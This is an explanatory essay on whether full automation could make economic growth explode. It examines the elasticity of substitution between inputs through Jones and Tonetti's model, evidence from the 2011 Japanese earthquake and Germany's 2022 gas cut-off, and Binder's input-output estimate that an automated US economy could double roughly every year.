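- **As in the computer industry.** Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in making computers. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks stay with people for ever.

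Infinite income means only that growth in the model accelerates without bound. The model includes capital, labour and ideas but no land, ore or sunlight, so nothing in it could stop that acceleration.

These figures have changed a good deal within months, although those for the slow scenario have stayed roughly the same. In the January slides for *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assumed σ = 0.5, and growth eventually exploded even at the historical pace, though output was only 4% above trend in 2040. The March 2026 version uses σ = 0.3, and growth at the historical pace no longer explodes when people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In Jones's slides from May, growth rises to 13% in the fast scenario and to 3% in the slow one.

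### Slow automation or a low σ?

A common objection is that this result comes from the assumed pace of automation. The blogger at Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical labour around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so the dispute is about when robots will be good enough. In the same post, however, the blogger attributes Jones's slow-growth result almost entirely to σ.

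The model itself allows a check. Jones and Tonetti define a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes, and if it is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate. For the case in which people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero, they give the approximation

Φ ≈ (q + x/(1 − σ))/g.

Here q is the rate at which people get better at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of total output, about 3%. With σ = 0.3, Φ is about 1 at the historical x of 1.7% and about 2 at the computer industry's x of 4%.

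At the historical pace of automation, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ from about 1 to 1.3. Keeping σ at 0.3 and raising the pace to 4% increases Φ to 2.1. At that faster pace, Φ is still 1.5 when σ = 0, so growth would explode even if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. Both numbers matter, but the pace of automation makes more difference over the range that Jones and Tonetti consider. The objection is right on this point, and the claim that slow growth comes almost entirely from σ is wrong.

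Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario partly answers this objection. It more than doubles the pace of automation, and the explosion still takes about 40 years. But its pace of 4% a year is modest by the objection's standards. At that rate, the number of tasks left to people halves in about 17 years. If machines went from 81% of tasks to 99% within a decade, they would be taking over about 29% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti did not calibrate a scenario close to that rate.

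Economic history gives only indirect evidence on whether such a pace is plausible, because the question is about robots and AI. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 race that the US defence research agency DARPA held for them. The post on Bayesian Investor replies that AI has since moved from single-task systems to systems whose learning carries over between tasks, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could hardly show this change. Both points have some force. Twenty years is a long time for one task, but developers would take much less time to solve all tasks with a general system than to solve each one separately.

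Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that one stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a set pattern. In reality, companies would direct research at whatever was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment in AI. Either change would let the slowest input respond to its own scarcity, which human labour in the model cannot do. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build, and how much they would speed up growth remains unclear.

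### Which tasks are weak links?

Assuming a single σ means treating every task as essential to everything. The economist Pascual Restrepo instead distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth cannot continue, from accessory work, which can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy expands. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, people may still do some of the accessory work without slowing growth. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that two examples from Jones and Tonetti's list, dementia care and professional sport, might resist automation but are not needed for industry to expand.

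The answer also depends on whether one measures GDP or physical output. If people insist on human nurses and human footballers, and σ between these services and other goods is below 1, spending shifts towards the services and GDP growth slows. Steel output need not slow, because making steel doesn't require them. Such services therefore look like weak links in a model of GDP but not in one of physical production.

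GATE, a scenario model released by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, combines all tasks using one constant substitution parameter and lets the user choose whether to include fixed factors. Leaving them out assumes that land and ore will not limit growth. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth, along with Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020) and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Erdil and Besiroglu examined several counterarguments, including production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They considered explosive growth plausible but did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

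Economists on both sides of this debate agree that complements do not rule out runaway growth. Jones and Tonetti describe three long-run outcomes when tasks are complements (σ below 1). If people keep 5% of tasks for ever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines take over every task, output becomes proportional to capital, and growth explodes as the machines keep improving. If people's share of tasks shrinks for ever without reaching zero, growth can explode or stay finite. Labour remains essential in this third case, but it concentrates on ever fewer tasks. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, at σ = 0.3 this concentration alone makes labour about 2.9% more effective each year, and the gain rises if automation speeds up.

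In these scenarios, the last weak link is always a person. The post on Bayesian Investor predicts that weak links will remain after 2030, but that they will mostly resemble limits on energy. In that case, a low σ affects growth much less, provided that builders can add power plants when energy is expensive.

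## How far real economies have replaced scarce inputs

In the last section, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.75 raised the ceiling on output about 3,000-fold, so the true value of σ matters a great deal. Economists have estimated it from an earthquake, a gas cut-off and long runs of factory records, with results ranging from almost 0 to about 8. Much of the difference seems to come from how long producers had to adjust, and some from what economists count as a single input.

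### When an input with a 1% share matters

Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem suggests that an input hardly matters to total output if its sales are small relative to GDP. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) illustrates this with oil. If oil producers get 1% less oil out of the same resources, total output falls by 1% times the ratio of oil sales to GDP. With sales at 2% of GDP, the loss is 0.02%. The loss is the same however easily users can replace oil. Under perfect competition, they buy oil until one more barrel is worth only its price to them, so the price already measures the value lost with each barrel.

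This works only for small shocks, because a serious shortage raises the price and often the input's share of spending too. World oil sales rose from 2% of GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so losing a given percentage of the oil supply would have done four times as much damage by then. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to large shocks. To a second approximation, the share that counts is the average of the share before the shock, s₀, and the share after it, s₁:

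change in log output ≈ ½(s₀ + s₁) × change in log supply.

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, apply this to a 30% fall in Germany's gas imports that takes gas from 1.2% of national spending to 4.8%. A 30% fall is a change of −0.357 in logarithms. Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 1.2% × 0.357, or 0.43%. The average share is 3%, so the corrected loss is 1.07%. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the correction almost triples the estimated damage to world output. (In Baqaee and Farhi's 2017 draft the estimate rose from 0.7% to 2.4% of world GDP.)

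How far the share rises depends on σ. The table uses the CES formula for an input that starts at 1% of costs, with the supply of everything else held constant.

| σ | Output loss if supply falls by 20% | By 30% | By 50% | Shortage at which the input takes half of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% | any |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 36% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 18% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.43% | 1.0% | 99% |
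| 1 | 0.22% | 0.36% | 0.69% | never |

If σ is 0.5 or more, one can safely ignore the loss of half the supply of an input this small. If σ is 0.1, one can ignore a shortage of 20% but not one of 50%. If σ is 0.05, a 30% shortage reduces output four times as much as a 20% shortage, because somewhere between the two the input reaches half of all costs. Beyond that point, output falls almost as fast as the supply of the input.

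An input can become scarce without shrinking if the rest of the economy grows faster. If everything else doubles while one input stays fixed, that input is 50% short relative to the rest. If the input has a 1% share, output then rises by 98% when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, by 64% when it is 0.1 and by only 27% when it is 0.05. This has already happened more slowly. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that spending shifted towards slow-growing bottleneck sectors between 1948 and 2014, reducing US productivity growth by a total of 20 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a year.

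Hulten's theorem can also be misleading when an input goes into making equipment. Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg found that a trade war could lower US consumption by 2.6% in the long run, but by only 0.6% if the capital stock stayed fixed. Tariffs make equipment more expensive, so firms end up with less of it. An automated economy that reinvested nearly all its output would be more exposed to this effect than today's economies are.

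### Weeks and months

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan, and Japanese manufacturing fell by roughly 15 percentage points within a month. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) studied the effect on American factories that relied on Japanese parts, especially those owned by Japanese companies. They took each firm's monthly imports from US customs records. They had no monthly output figures, so they used the firms' exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy.

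At the Japanese-owned firms, output fell immediately and by about the same percentage as imported parts, as it would if inputs were used in fixed proportions. Using data from the six months before and after the disaster, Boehm and colleagues estimated σ at 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and at 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's capital and labour. Firms without Japanese owners could substitute between materials somewhat more easily, with a σ of 0.42 to 0.62. This is probably because Japanese-owned firms import mostly from other branches of the same company, which presumably make specialised parts that nobody else sells.

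These figures are about as low as estimates of σ get, partly because nobody expected the disaster and imports were back on trend by October. A car maker that expects its usual parts in the autumn has little reason to redesign the car in April. Boehm and colleagues warn that an elasticity is specific to the time horizon and kind of shock it was estimated from.

Over a full year, firms can replace inputs more easily. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, studied the same earthquake inside Japan, using records of who supplied whom for about half of the country's companies. Sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area than at more distant firms, and 2.8 points lower at those firms' customers. Yet the paper's estimate of σ between different supplies is 1.18, which makes them weak substitutes. Its estimate between supplies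 as a whole and a firm's capital and labour is 0.60.

Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off Japan's GDP growth. The four worst-hit prefectures produce only 4.6% of Japan's output, so the 2.2-point fall in their own growth would by itself have lowered national growth by only 0.1 points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the loss in their model would have been 0.21 points. The estimates of σ are less certain than they look, because the researchers had no data on the damage at each firm and assumed that every firm in the area lost 32.5% of its capital. With other plausible rates of damage, the estimate of 0.60 ranges from 0.40 to 0.69.

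The lockdowns of 2020 allowed a different kind of test. In a standard input-output model with fixed proportions, a steel mill stops when its management consultants stay at home, just as it does when the iron ore runs out. Pichler and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Propagation of Pandemic Shocks with a Dynamic Input-Output Model* (2022), asked industry analysts which inputs each industry needs to keep running. In their model, production stops only when stocks of one of those critical inputs run out. The model accurately forecast the fall in British output in the second quarter of 2020. For short disruptions, then, σ may be zero for a few pairs of inputs and hardly matter for the rest, because an industry can do without many of its inputs for a few months.

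### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Germany bought about half its gas from Russia. Gas supplied 27% of the country's primary energy but made up about 1% of national spending. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued fiercely over what would happen if Russian gas stopped.

Nine economists published an answer within two weeks, later published in a journal as *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024). They assumed that Germany would have 30% less gas and calculated the loss in several ways. A model of 30 sectors trading across 40 countries gave a loss of less than 0.3% of national spending, and the formula with the average cost share gave about 1%. As a cautious upper estimate, they used the CES formula with σ = 0.1, which gave 2.2% of GDP. They added a safety margin and announced a range of 0.5% to 3%. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations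 put the loss at 6% to 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that relying on such mathematical models was irresponsible.

The economist François Geerolf took Scholz's side. In *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo*, he accepts the CES formula for the sake of argument and shows how heavily the estimated loss depends on σ. If σ for gas were 0.04 instead of 0.1, the same 30% shortage would reduce GDP by 15.3%. In the survey of past estimates that Bachmann and colleagues used, the mean short-run σ for gas is 0.18, but the median is 0.12 and a quarter of the estimates are 0.05 or lower. A σ in that lowest quarter implies a loss of at least 11.3% of GDP. Using an average σ also understates the expected loss, because losses grow much faster as σ approaches zero than they shrink as it rises.

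He has deeper doubts about the formula itself. At σ = 0.1, gas has to become 35 times as expensive before users give up 30% of it, and he finds it hard to believe that GDP would then fall by only 2.3%. Many firms would close. σ may also change as a shortage gets worse. A chemical plant can burn another fuel for heat, but it has no substitute for the gas it uses as a raw material. If users make the easy replacements first, estimates from mild shortages overstate how easily they can replace gas in severe ones.

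Moll and colleagues, who include two of the original nine, argue that even a little substitution greatly reduces the loss. In their example of a 20% shortage, σ = 0.05 reduces the loss from 20% to 2.7%. Geerolf's figure of 11.3% for the same σ is for a 30% shortage. Both figures are correct and appear in the table above. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the shortage.

Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany sharply from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. According to Moll and colleagues, the missing gas amounted to 41% of what Germany had previously used in the same months, from July to March. Extra imports from other countries made up 33%, and consumption fell by about 20%. Industry used 26% less gas. If it had needed gas in fixed proportion to output, its production would also have fallen by 26%. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell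 by nearly 20%, while output in the rest of industry declined only slightly. An engineer given a week's notice might have ruled out some of the changes that firms made. One firm, for example, switched its glass furnaces from gas to fuel oil.

German GDP grew by 1.8% in 2022, although it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter. To estimate the cost of the cut-off, Bachmann and colleagues compare actual GDP with the joint forecast that Germany's main economic research institutes made that spring. Output over the next four quarters was 1.9% below the forecast, and the gap reached 3% after a year. They regard this as an upper bound on the cost, because it attributes the whole shortfall to the energy crisis.

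Gas rose from about 1% to about 4% of national spending, while gas consumption fell by 20%. In the CES formula, these changes imply a σ of roughly 0.14. This estimate is crude, but it is between the median and the mean of the earlier estimates.

So the forecasts of 6% to 12% were wrong, and so was the assumption of fixed proportions. The episode is weaker evidence about severe shortages, because consumption fell by a fifth, not the 30% that both sides had debated, and Germany had some months to prepare. Moll and colleagues reply that storage was about 65% full at the end of the winter, and would still have been about 25% full if the gas had stopped at the end of March. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that their forecasts were right but points out that they assume governments let high prices reach gas users, who would otherwise have no reason to save.

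The German case is probably too encouraging a guide to a fully automated world economy. Germany replaced most of the missing gas with gas from elsewhere and imported more of the products that take a lot of gas to make. The world as a whole can't import anything, so it would have to rely on the other adjustments if an input were scarce everywhere.

### Years and decades

Firms can replace one material with another much more freely when they have several years to do it. Peter and Ruane (2020) studied Indian factories and found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 4.7 to 8 between broad categories of materials over seven years.

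| Study | Between different materials | Between materials and capital plus labour |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues: Japanese-owned firms in the US, six months | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Carvalho and colleagues: firms in Japan, one year | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Peter and Ruane: factories in India, seven years for materials | 4.7–8 | 0.6 |

The middle column rises steeply with time, but the last one stops rising after the first year. A firm with time to adjust can swap steel for aluminium, but it still needs about as much material for each machine and worker. Oberfield and Raval found a similar result for US factories, where σ between materials and capital plus labour ranges from 0.57 to 1.03 depending on the year. The three studies differ in country and method as well as time span, so the trend is only suggestive. Results for whole sectors are also less favourable to substitution than those for firms.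 Atalay (2017), as reported by Carvalho and colleagues, found that the goods of different US industries are complements.

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimates that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour is 0.5 to 0.7 in US manufacturing as a whole. That figure matters less once robots supply the labour. None of the studies cited here measures σ between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.3.

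Energy shows how replacement can happen even when σ is close to zero. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson found that from one year to the next, US firms barely replaced energy with capital or labour when its price rose. But after the oil shocks of the 1970s, energy-saving technology began to improve much faster. Over decades, it replaced energy in a way that switching between existing methods could not. A low σ in annual data is therefore a poor guide to the long run, provided that people have a reason and enough time to invent ways around the shortage.

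An economy is also more flexible than the factories in it. In 1955 Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy can have a σ of 1 even if every firm in it has a σ of 0, because customers and resources move between firms that use inputs in different proportions. Moll and colleagues think this explains why German managers were so pessimistic. The managers may have been right that their own plants could not do without gas, but wrong to think the same was true of the whole German economy.

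### Compute or experiments?

An estimate of σ for AI research shows how much can depend on the definition of an input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether AI laboratories can replace computing power with researchers. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to measure how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

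Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between researchers and computing power, so researchers can replace computing power easily. They then replace computing power in the estimate with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at the scale of its largest models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. With this input, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

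In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware depends largely on which estimate is right, and the data can't show which one is. They had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they accept that the second estimate could be badly wrong. A study of physical inputs could likewise find easy substitution if it counted tonnes of steel, but none if it counted tonnes of one particular alloy.

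### If the economy doubled every year

An automated economy that doubled every year would need much larger adjustments than Germany made when its gas consumption fell by a fifth over nine months. If the supply of an input stood still for a year, it would halve relative to everything else. At σ = 0.1, the CES formula implies that the input's price would rise about a thousandfold. European gas prices rose roughly sevenfold during 2021, and most estimates of σ come from much smaller changes.

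When prices change this much, the formula could err in either direction. If Geerolf is right that users make the easy replacements first, σ would fall and the damage would be worse than the table suggests. But very high prices also make methods worthwhile that nobody considers today. Chemists can make methane, the main component of natural gas, from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. That is far too expensive at normal prices, but not if gas costs a hundred times as much. Once such a method exists at scale, it caps the price and the shortage stops getting worse.

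The other difficulty is that adjustment takes time. If it takes a fixed number of years, the relevant estimates for an economy that doubles annually are those measured over six months or a year, and they are low. But part of the delay is engineering work. Geerolf notes that finding ways to use less gas takes time, resources and research by engineers, and that the cost probably depends on how many people with the right skills are available. AI could make those skills abundant. It could redesign thousands of products at once, and each design might take days instead of months. Tests that depend on slow physical processes, such as corrosion or wear, would be harder to speed up unless simulations could replace them. No existing estimate comes from an economy where AI did the engineering, so how much this would raise σ within a year is a guess.

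Fast growth would also reduce the delay caused by long-lived equipment. Firms rarely scrap a good furnace because fuel has become more expensive, so a new design spreads only as fast as they buy new equipment. In an economy that grows by 2% a year and loses 5% of its equipment to wear, half of all equipment is more than ten years old. In one that doubles every year, at least half is less than a year old, and builders can choose a different design for all of it. Planners of a steadily growing economy could also often calculate a year ahead which inputs would fall behind and begin the redesign before the price rose, whereas nobody in Japan knew in February 2011 that parts would run out in March.

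## What US industry data say about the maximum growth rate

Official US statistics record what every industry buys and what equipment it owns, which is nearly all the data needed for the matrices A and B. Binder used these statistics to calculate the maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy that reinvests all its output. With the production methods of 2017, such an economy would double roughly once a year, and no single slow sector accounts for that rate. When he allowed other methods that industry already uses or once used, the doubling time fell to between four and eight months.

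### From the 2017 accounts to a growth rate

The Bureau of Economic Analysis builds detailed input-output tables from a survey held every five years. The latest set, for 2017, covers 402 industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 398 for which the tables track both the product and the industry that mainly makes it. The entries of the matrix A, taken from these tables, are the dollars of each product that an industry uses up per dollar of output.

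The equipment matrix, B, takes more work because the capital stock statistics cover only about 70 broad industries. Each of the 398 sectors therefore gets the capital intensity of its broad industry. Other tables divide that capital into about 60 types, such as trucks, metalworking machines and warehouses, and Binder matches each type to the sector that makes it. He also adds roads, water systems and public power companies, which private industry relies on but doesn't own, raising the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and structures 2–4%. In the model, output must replace these losses before any of it counts as growth.

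Two extra sectors, one making robot bodies and the other running data centres, replace the workforce. At Binder's central estimates, a $30,000 robot working almost non-stop does the physical work of about four people, and a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130 people. Nobody mass-produces such robots yet, so Binder estimates the inputs needed to make them by combining those used to make machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment.

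A rough calculation shows why the maximum growth rate is near one doubling a year. US GDP in 2017 was about $19.5 trillion. If all of it could become equipment and structures, US industry's $34 trillion capital stock would grow by 57% in a year, or by about half after replacing what wears out. The full model gives a rate of 0.61 per year when labour costs nothing and plants run as they do today. Annual doubling is possible mostly because the capital of US industry is worth less than two years of GDP. But most of that GDP consists of services and consumer goods, which cannot become machinery, so the detailed tables are needed to show whether an economy with a different mix of sectors could grow as fast.

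### Rates at different levels of plant use

A machine that runs more hours a week produces more, so the growth rate depends on how many hours plants run their machines. Binder compares current use with three higher levels. At full production, every machine runs throughout the shifts a plant already staffs. At emergency use, plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. The theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week, with no downtime.

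Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more. All figures are growth rates per year.

| Assumptions | Current use | Full production | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and chips replace labour at central cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
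| Delays of one month for equipment and six for structures | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

In the second row, the doubling time falls from 1.2 years at current use to less than seven months at the theoretical maximum. With higher mining costs and delays, the growth rate at emergency use is 0.59, a doubling time of about 1.2 years. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Robots could change tools and service machines faster than people do, but hot equipment would still have to cool down.

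The evidence for those two columns is weaker than for the first. The Census Bureau survey behind them covers only manufacturing, and its emergency figure is an estimate of what plants could produce, not a record of what they have produced. For construction, Binder relies on working hours, which average 40 a week and so could increase fourfold. The official depreciation rates also don't vary with how hard a machine is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rates in the first row would fall by only about 0.025 at emergency use and 0.09 at the maximum.

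The last row comes from a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more of it later and chooses a growth rate of (maximum rate − ρ)/η. Here ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The row uses ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. A simpler rule gives a similar result. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to people. Competition could push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that an arms race or an attempt to remake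 the world could absorb any amount of output. That is true, but the maximum rate is only a limit on how fast an economy could grow, and its owners might choose to grow more slowly.

### An economy that mostly builds

Construction, machinery and metals would make up a much larger share of an economy growing at its maximum rate than of today's. With the central estimates of robot and chip costs, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. These shares are rough because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal as the economy shifted.

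Most services drop out of the calculation, so AI need not replace waiters, doctors or lawyers, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* later points out. But it must replace workers in construction, machining and metal production, and the calculation assumes that it can.

### Short payback times and a much slower economy

If one sector set the pace, its payback time would be close to the time the whole economy needs to reproduce itself. Binder calculated payback times for an economy slightly different from the one in the table above. As before, robots and chips replace labour at central cost and plants run at emergency use, but he also removes capital that only serves human staff, such as offices. New plants start producing at once, and mining costs stay as they are. This economy's maximum growth rate is 1.15 per year.

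| Sector | Payback time (years) | Its own limit on growth (per year) | Share of its output that goes into its own expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 9.0 | 13% |
| Electric power | 0.082 | 12.3 | 9% |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 12.6 | 9% |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 20.1 | 6% |
| Computing | 0.028 | 35.8 | 3% |

Oil and gas have the longest payback time of any sector, at about six weeks. If this were the only limit, the economy could double every four weeks. But it takes about seven months to double, so using this limit as a forecast would overestimate the growth rate almost eightfold.

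The last column, the growth rate multiplied by the payback time, shows where the difference comes from. Oil and gas producers use only 13% of their output, directly and through suppliers, to expand their own industry. The other 87% goes into steel mills, machine shops, power plants and everything else that has to grow at the same time. Steel makers use an even smaller share of their steel to expand their own industry.

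Binder also removed energy from the model, so that no sector needed any. The maximum growth rate rose from 1.15 to only about 1.5, because the economy still had to make all its machinery, metal and buildings. If energy alone had been holding growth back, the rate should have risen to near the next limit, which is 12.6 for machine tools.

Some sectors, such as construction, matter more to growth than their payback times indicate. Builders work mainly with machinery and vehicles, so construction needs little of its own output to expand, and its payback time is shorter than those of the energy sectors. But it still slows growth because all the other sectors need buildings, and structures account for about half the value of the capital in the model.

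This result applies to an economy that runs largely on fossil fuels. If solar panels supplied the energy instead, one payback time would be much longer than the others.

### Why the best recipe depends on the return on capital

All these rates assume that producers keep their 2017 recipes even though machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold. One might expect such a large shift in demand to change how producers make things. Paul Samuelson's non-substitution theorem of 1951 gives conditions under which it would not:

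- Labour is the only input that nobody can produce.
- Every industry has constant returns to scale.
- Each process makes a single product.

Each industry may have many production methods to choose from, but its cheapest method stays the cheapest whatever mix of goods people want. This is because the cost of each good depends only on the labour that goes into it, directly and through suppliers. If demand for machines doubles, making them takes twice as much labour, but the labour per machine stays the same. Relative prices therefore don't change, and producers have no reason to substitute one input for another.

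Economists later extended the theorem to durable equipment, but only for a given return on capital, because the cost of a recipe then includes the cost of tying money up in machines. The theorem supports applying observed recipes to a very different mix of sectors. It also shows why those recipes would stop being the best ones after automation, when the return on capital would be many times higher.

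Suppose a factory can choose between a machine that costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years and one that costs $60,000 and lasts five. For simplicity, assume the first loses a thirtieth of its value each year and the second a fifth. A machine's yearly cost is its price times the sum of the return on capital and this rate of loss. At a 5% return, the durable machine costs about $8,300 a year and the cheaper one $15,000. At a 70% return, they cost about $73,300 and $54,000. The factory should choose the cheaper machine once the return passes about 22%.

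A higher return can only widen the gap between the 2017 recipes and the best ones. Producers could always keep using the old recipes, so a calculation that holds those recipes fixed underestimates the maximum growth rate, provided that its data are right and raw materials don't become more expensive. The theorem doesn't hold where industries compete for land or ore, or where one process makes several products, as an oil refinery does.

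### What other known methods could add

Binder then relaxed the fixed recipes without assuming any new technology. He assumed that plants run at emergency use, robots and chips have their central cost, and owners reinvest everything. He set each sector's lead time by the fastest construction on record, with no time for permits. He did not recalculate the effect of rising mining costs. With the 2017 recipes, these assumptions give a growth rate of 0.68 per year.

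Binder is most confident in the step that removes what factories and mines buy only because people work there. The largest item is office buildings, owned or rented. He also removes payroll systems, staff lunches, and a tenth of the cost of vehicles and mobile machinery, to account for things like driver's cabs. This raises the rate to 0.88. The figure of 1.15 above was higher because it left out lead times. Some of the cuts are guesses, as Binder admits for legal, accounting and consulting services, which an automated firm would still partly need.

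Binder is less sure how much factories could gain from cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine does nearly all of its work when it is a negligible part of the capital stock. But many things cannot be made much lighter just because they need not last. A foundation, for example, has to carry its load from the first day. Binder had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimate how far designers could trade durability for lower cost in each type of capital, but no measurements support the estimates. If they are right, this step alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from structures.

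Better management would raise the maximum growth rate a little. In a typical manufacturing industry, plants at the 90th percentile of productivity make roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. Part of the gain would be labour savings, which hardly matter once labour is cheap.

Cheap labour also gives producers a reason to use more labour and less machinery. In Binder's model, robots and chips do a person's work for about 8% of today's wage. He models the substitution between labour and capital in each sector with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, taking the elasticity, σ, from studies of manufacturing. In half of the sectors, the machinery and structures needed per unit of output fall by more than half. Binder warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously,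 because the estimates of σ come from small changes in wages, whereas the cost of labour in his model falls by more than nine-tenths.

All four changes together give a rate of 1.28 per year, or 1.41 if equipment can become as light as Claude estimated.

Old input-output tables help test whether industry could use less capital, because they record how factories actually operated. Binder found that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. For seventy years, firms replaced expensive workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital per unit of output. If a 1947 steel mill employed fifty people where a modern one employs five, but tied up less capital per tonne, the older mill would be the better choice for an economy with cheap robots.

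Binder therefore let an optimisation program choose among recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Recipes from different years can share goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, and all of them use robots and chips from 2017. Other inputs must come from the same year's recipes, so a 1972 smelter also uses 1972 construction methods and 1972 law firms. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make goods that he considers comparable with those of at least some earlier years. The program picks the oldest recipes mainly for heavy industrial materials and uses 1987 recipes for most machinery.

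| Methods allowed | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipes | 0.68 | 12 |
| 2017 recipes without offices and services for human staff | 0.88 | 9 |
| The same, plus lighter equipment, better management and more labour-intensive methods | 1.28–1.41 | 6 |
| Recipes from 1947 to 2017 for goods comparable by weight or energy, without offices and services for staff | 1.12 | 7 |
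| Recipes from 1947 to 2017 for all 97 comparable sectors, plus lighter equipment and better management | 1.69–1.84 | 5 |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year. Of the figures above 1, 1.12 has the firmest support, because a tonne of aluminium or a kilowatt-hour of electricity is much the same in any year. The highest figures also rely on comparing goods by their inflation-adjusted value, and Binder becomes less confident as he adds these comparisons.

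Even the comparisons by weight may overstate what the old recipes could produce, because Binder applies the 2017 estimates of spare capacity to all five years. If plants ran closer to their limits in 1947 than in 2017, they had less spare capacity to use in an emergency. Some of the capital that firms have added since 1947 also controls pollution, and an economy without it would be more polluted.

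### How far to trust the figures

Data from other countries give broadly similar results. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with free labour and plants running as they do now. The rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. These figures exclude Ireland, where multinationals report profits from production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look faulty. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate, because Chinese industry uses more labour. The similar results make it unlikely that the US rate comes from a quirk of the American accounts, but the method is nearly the same for every country, so an error in it could affect them all.

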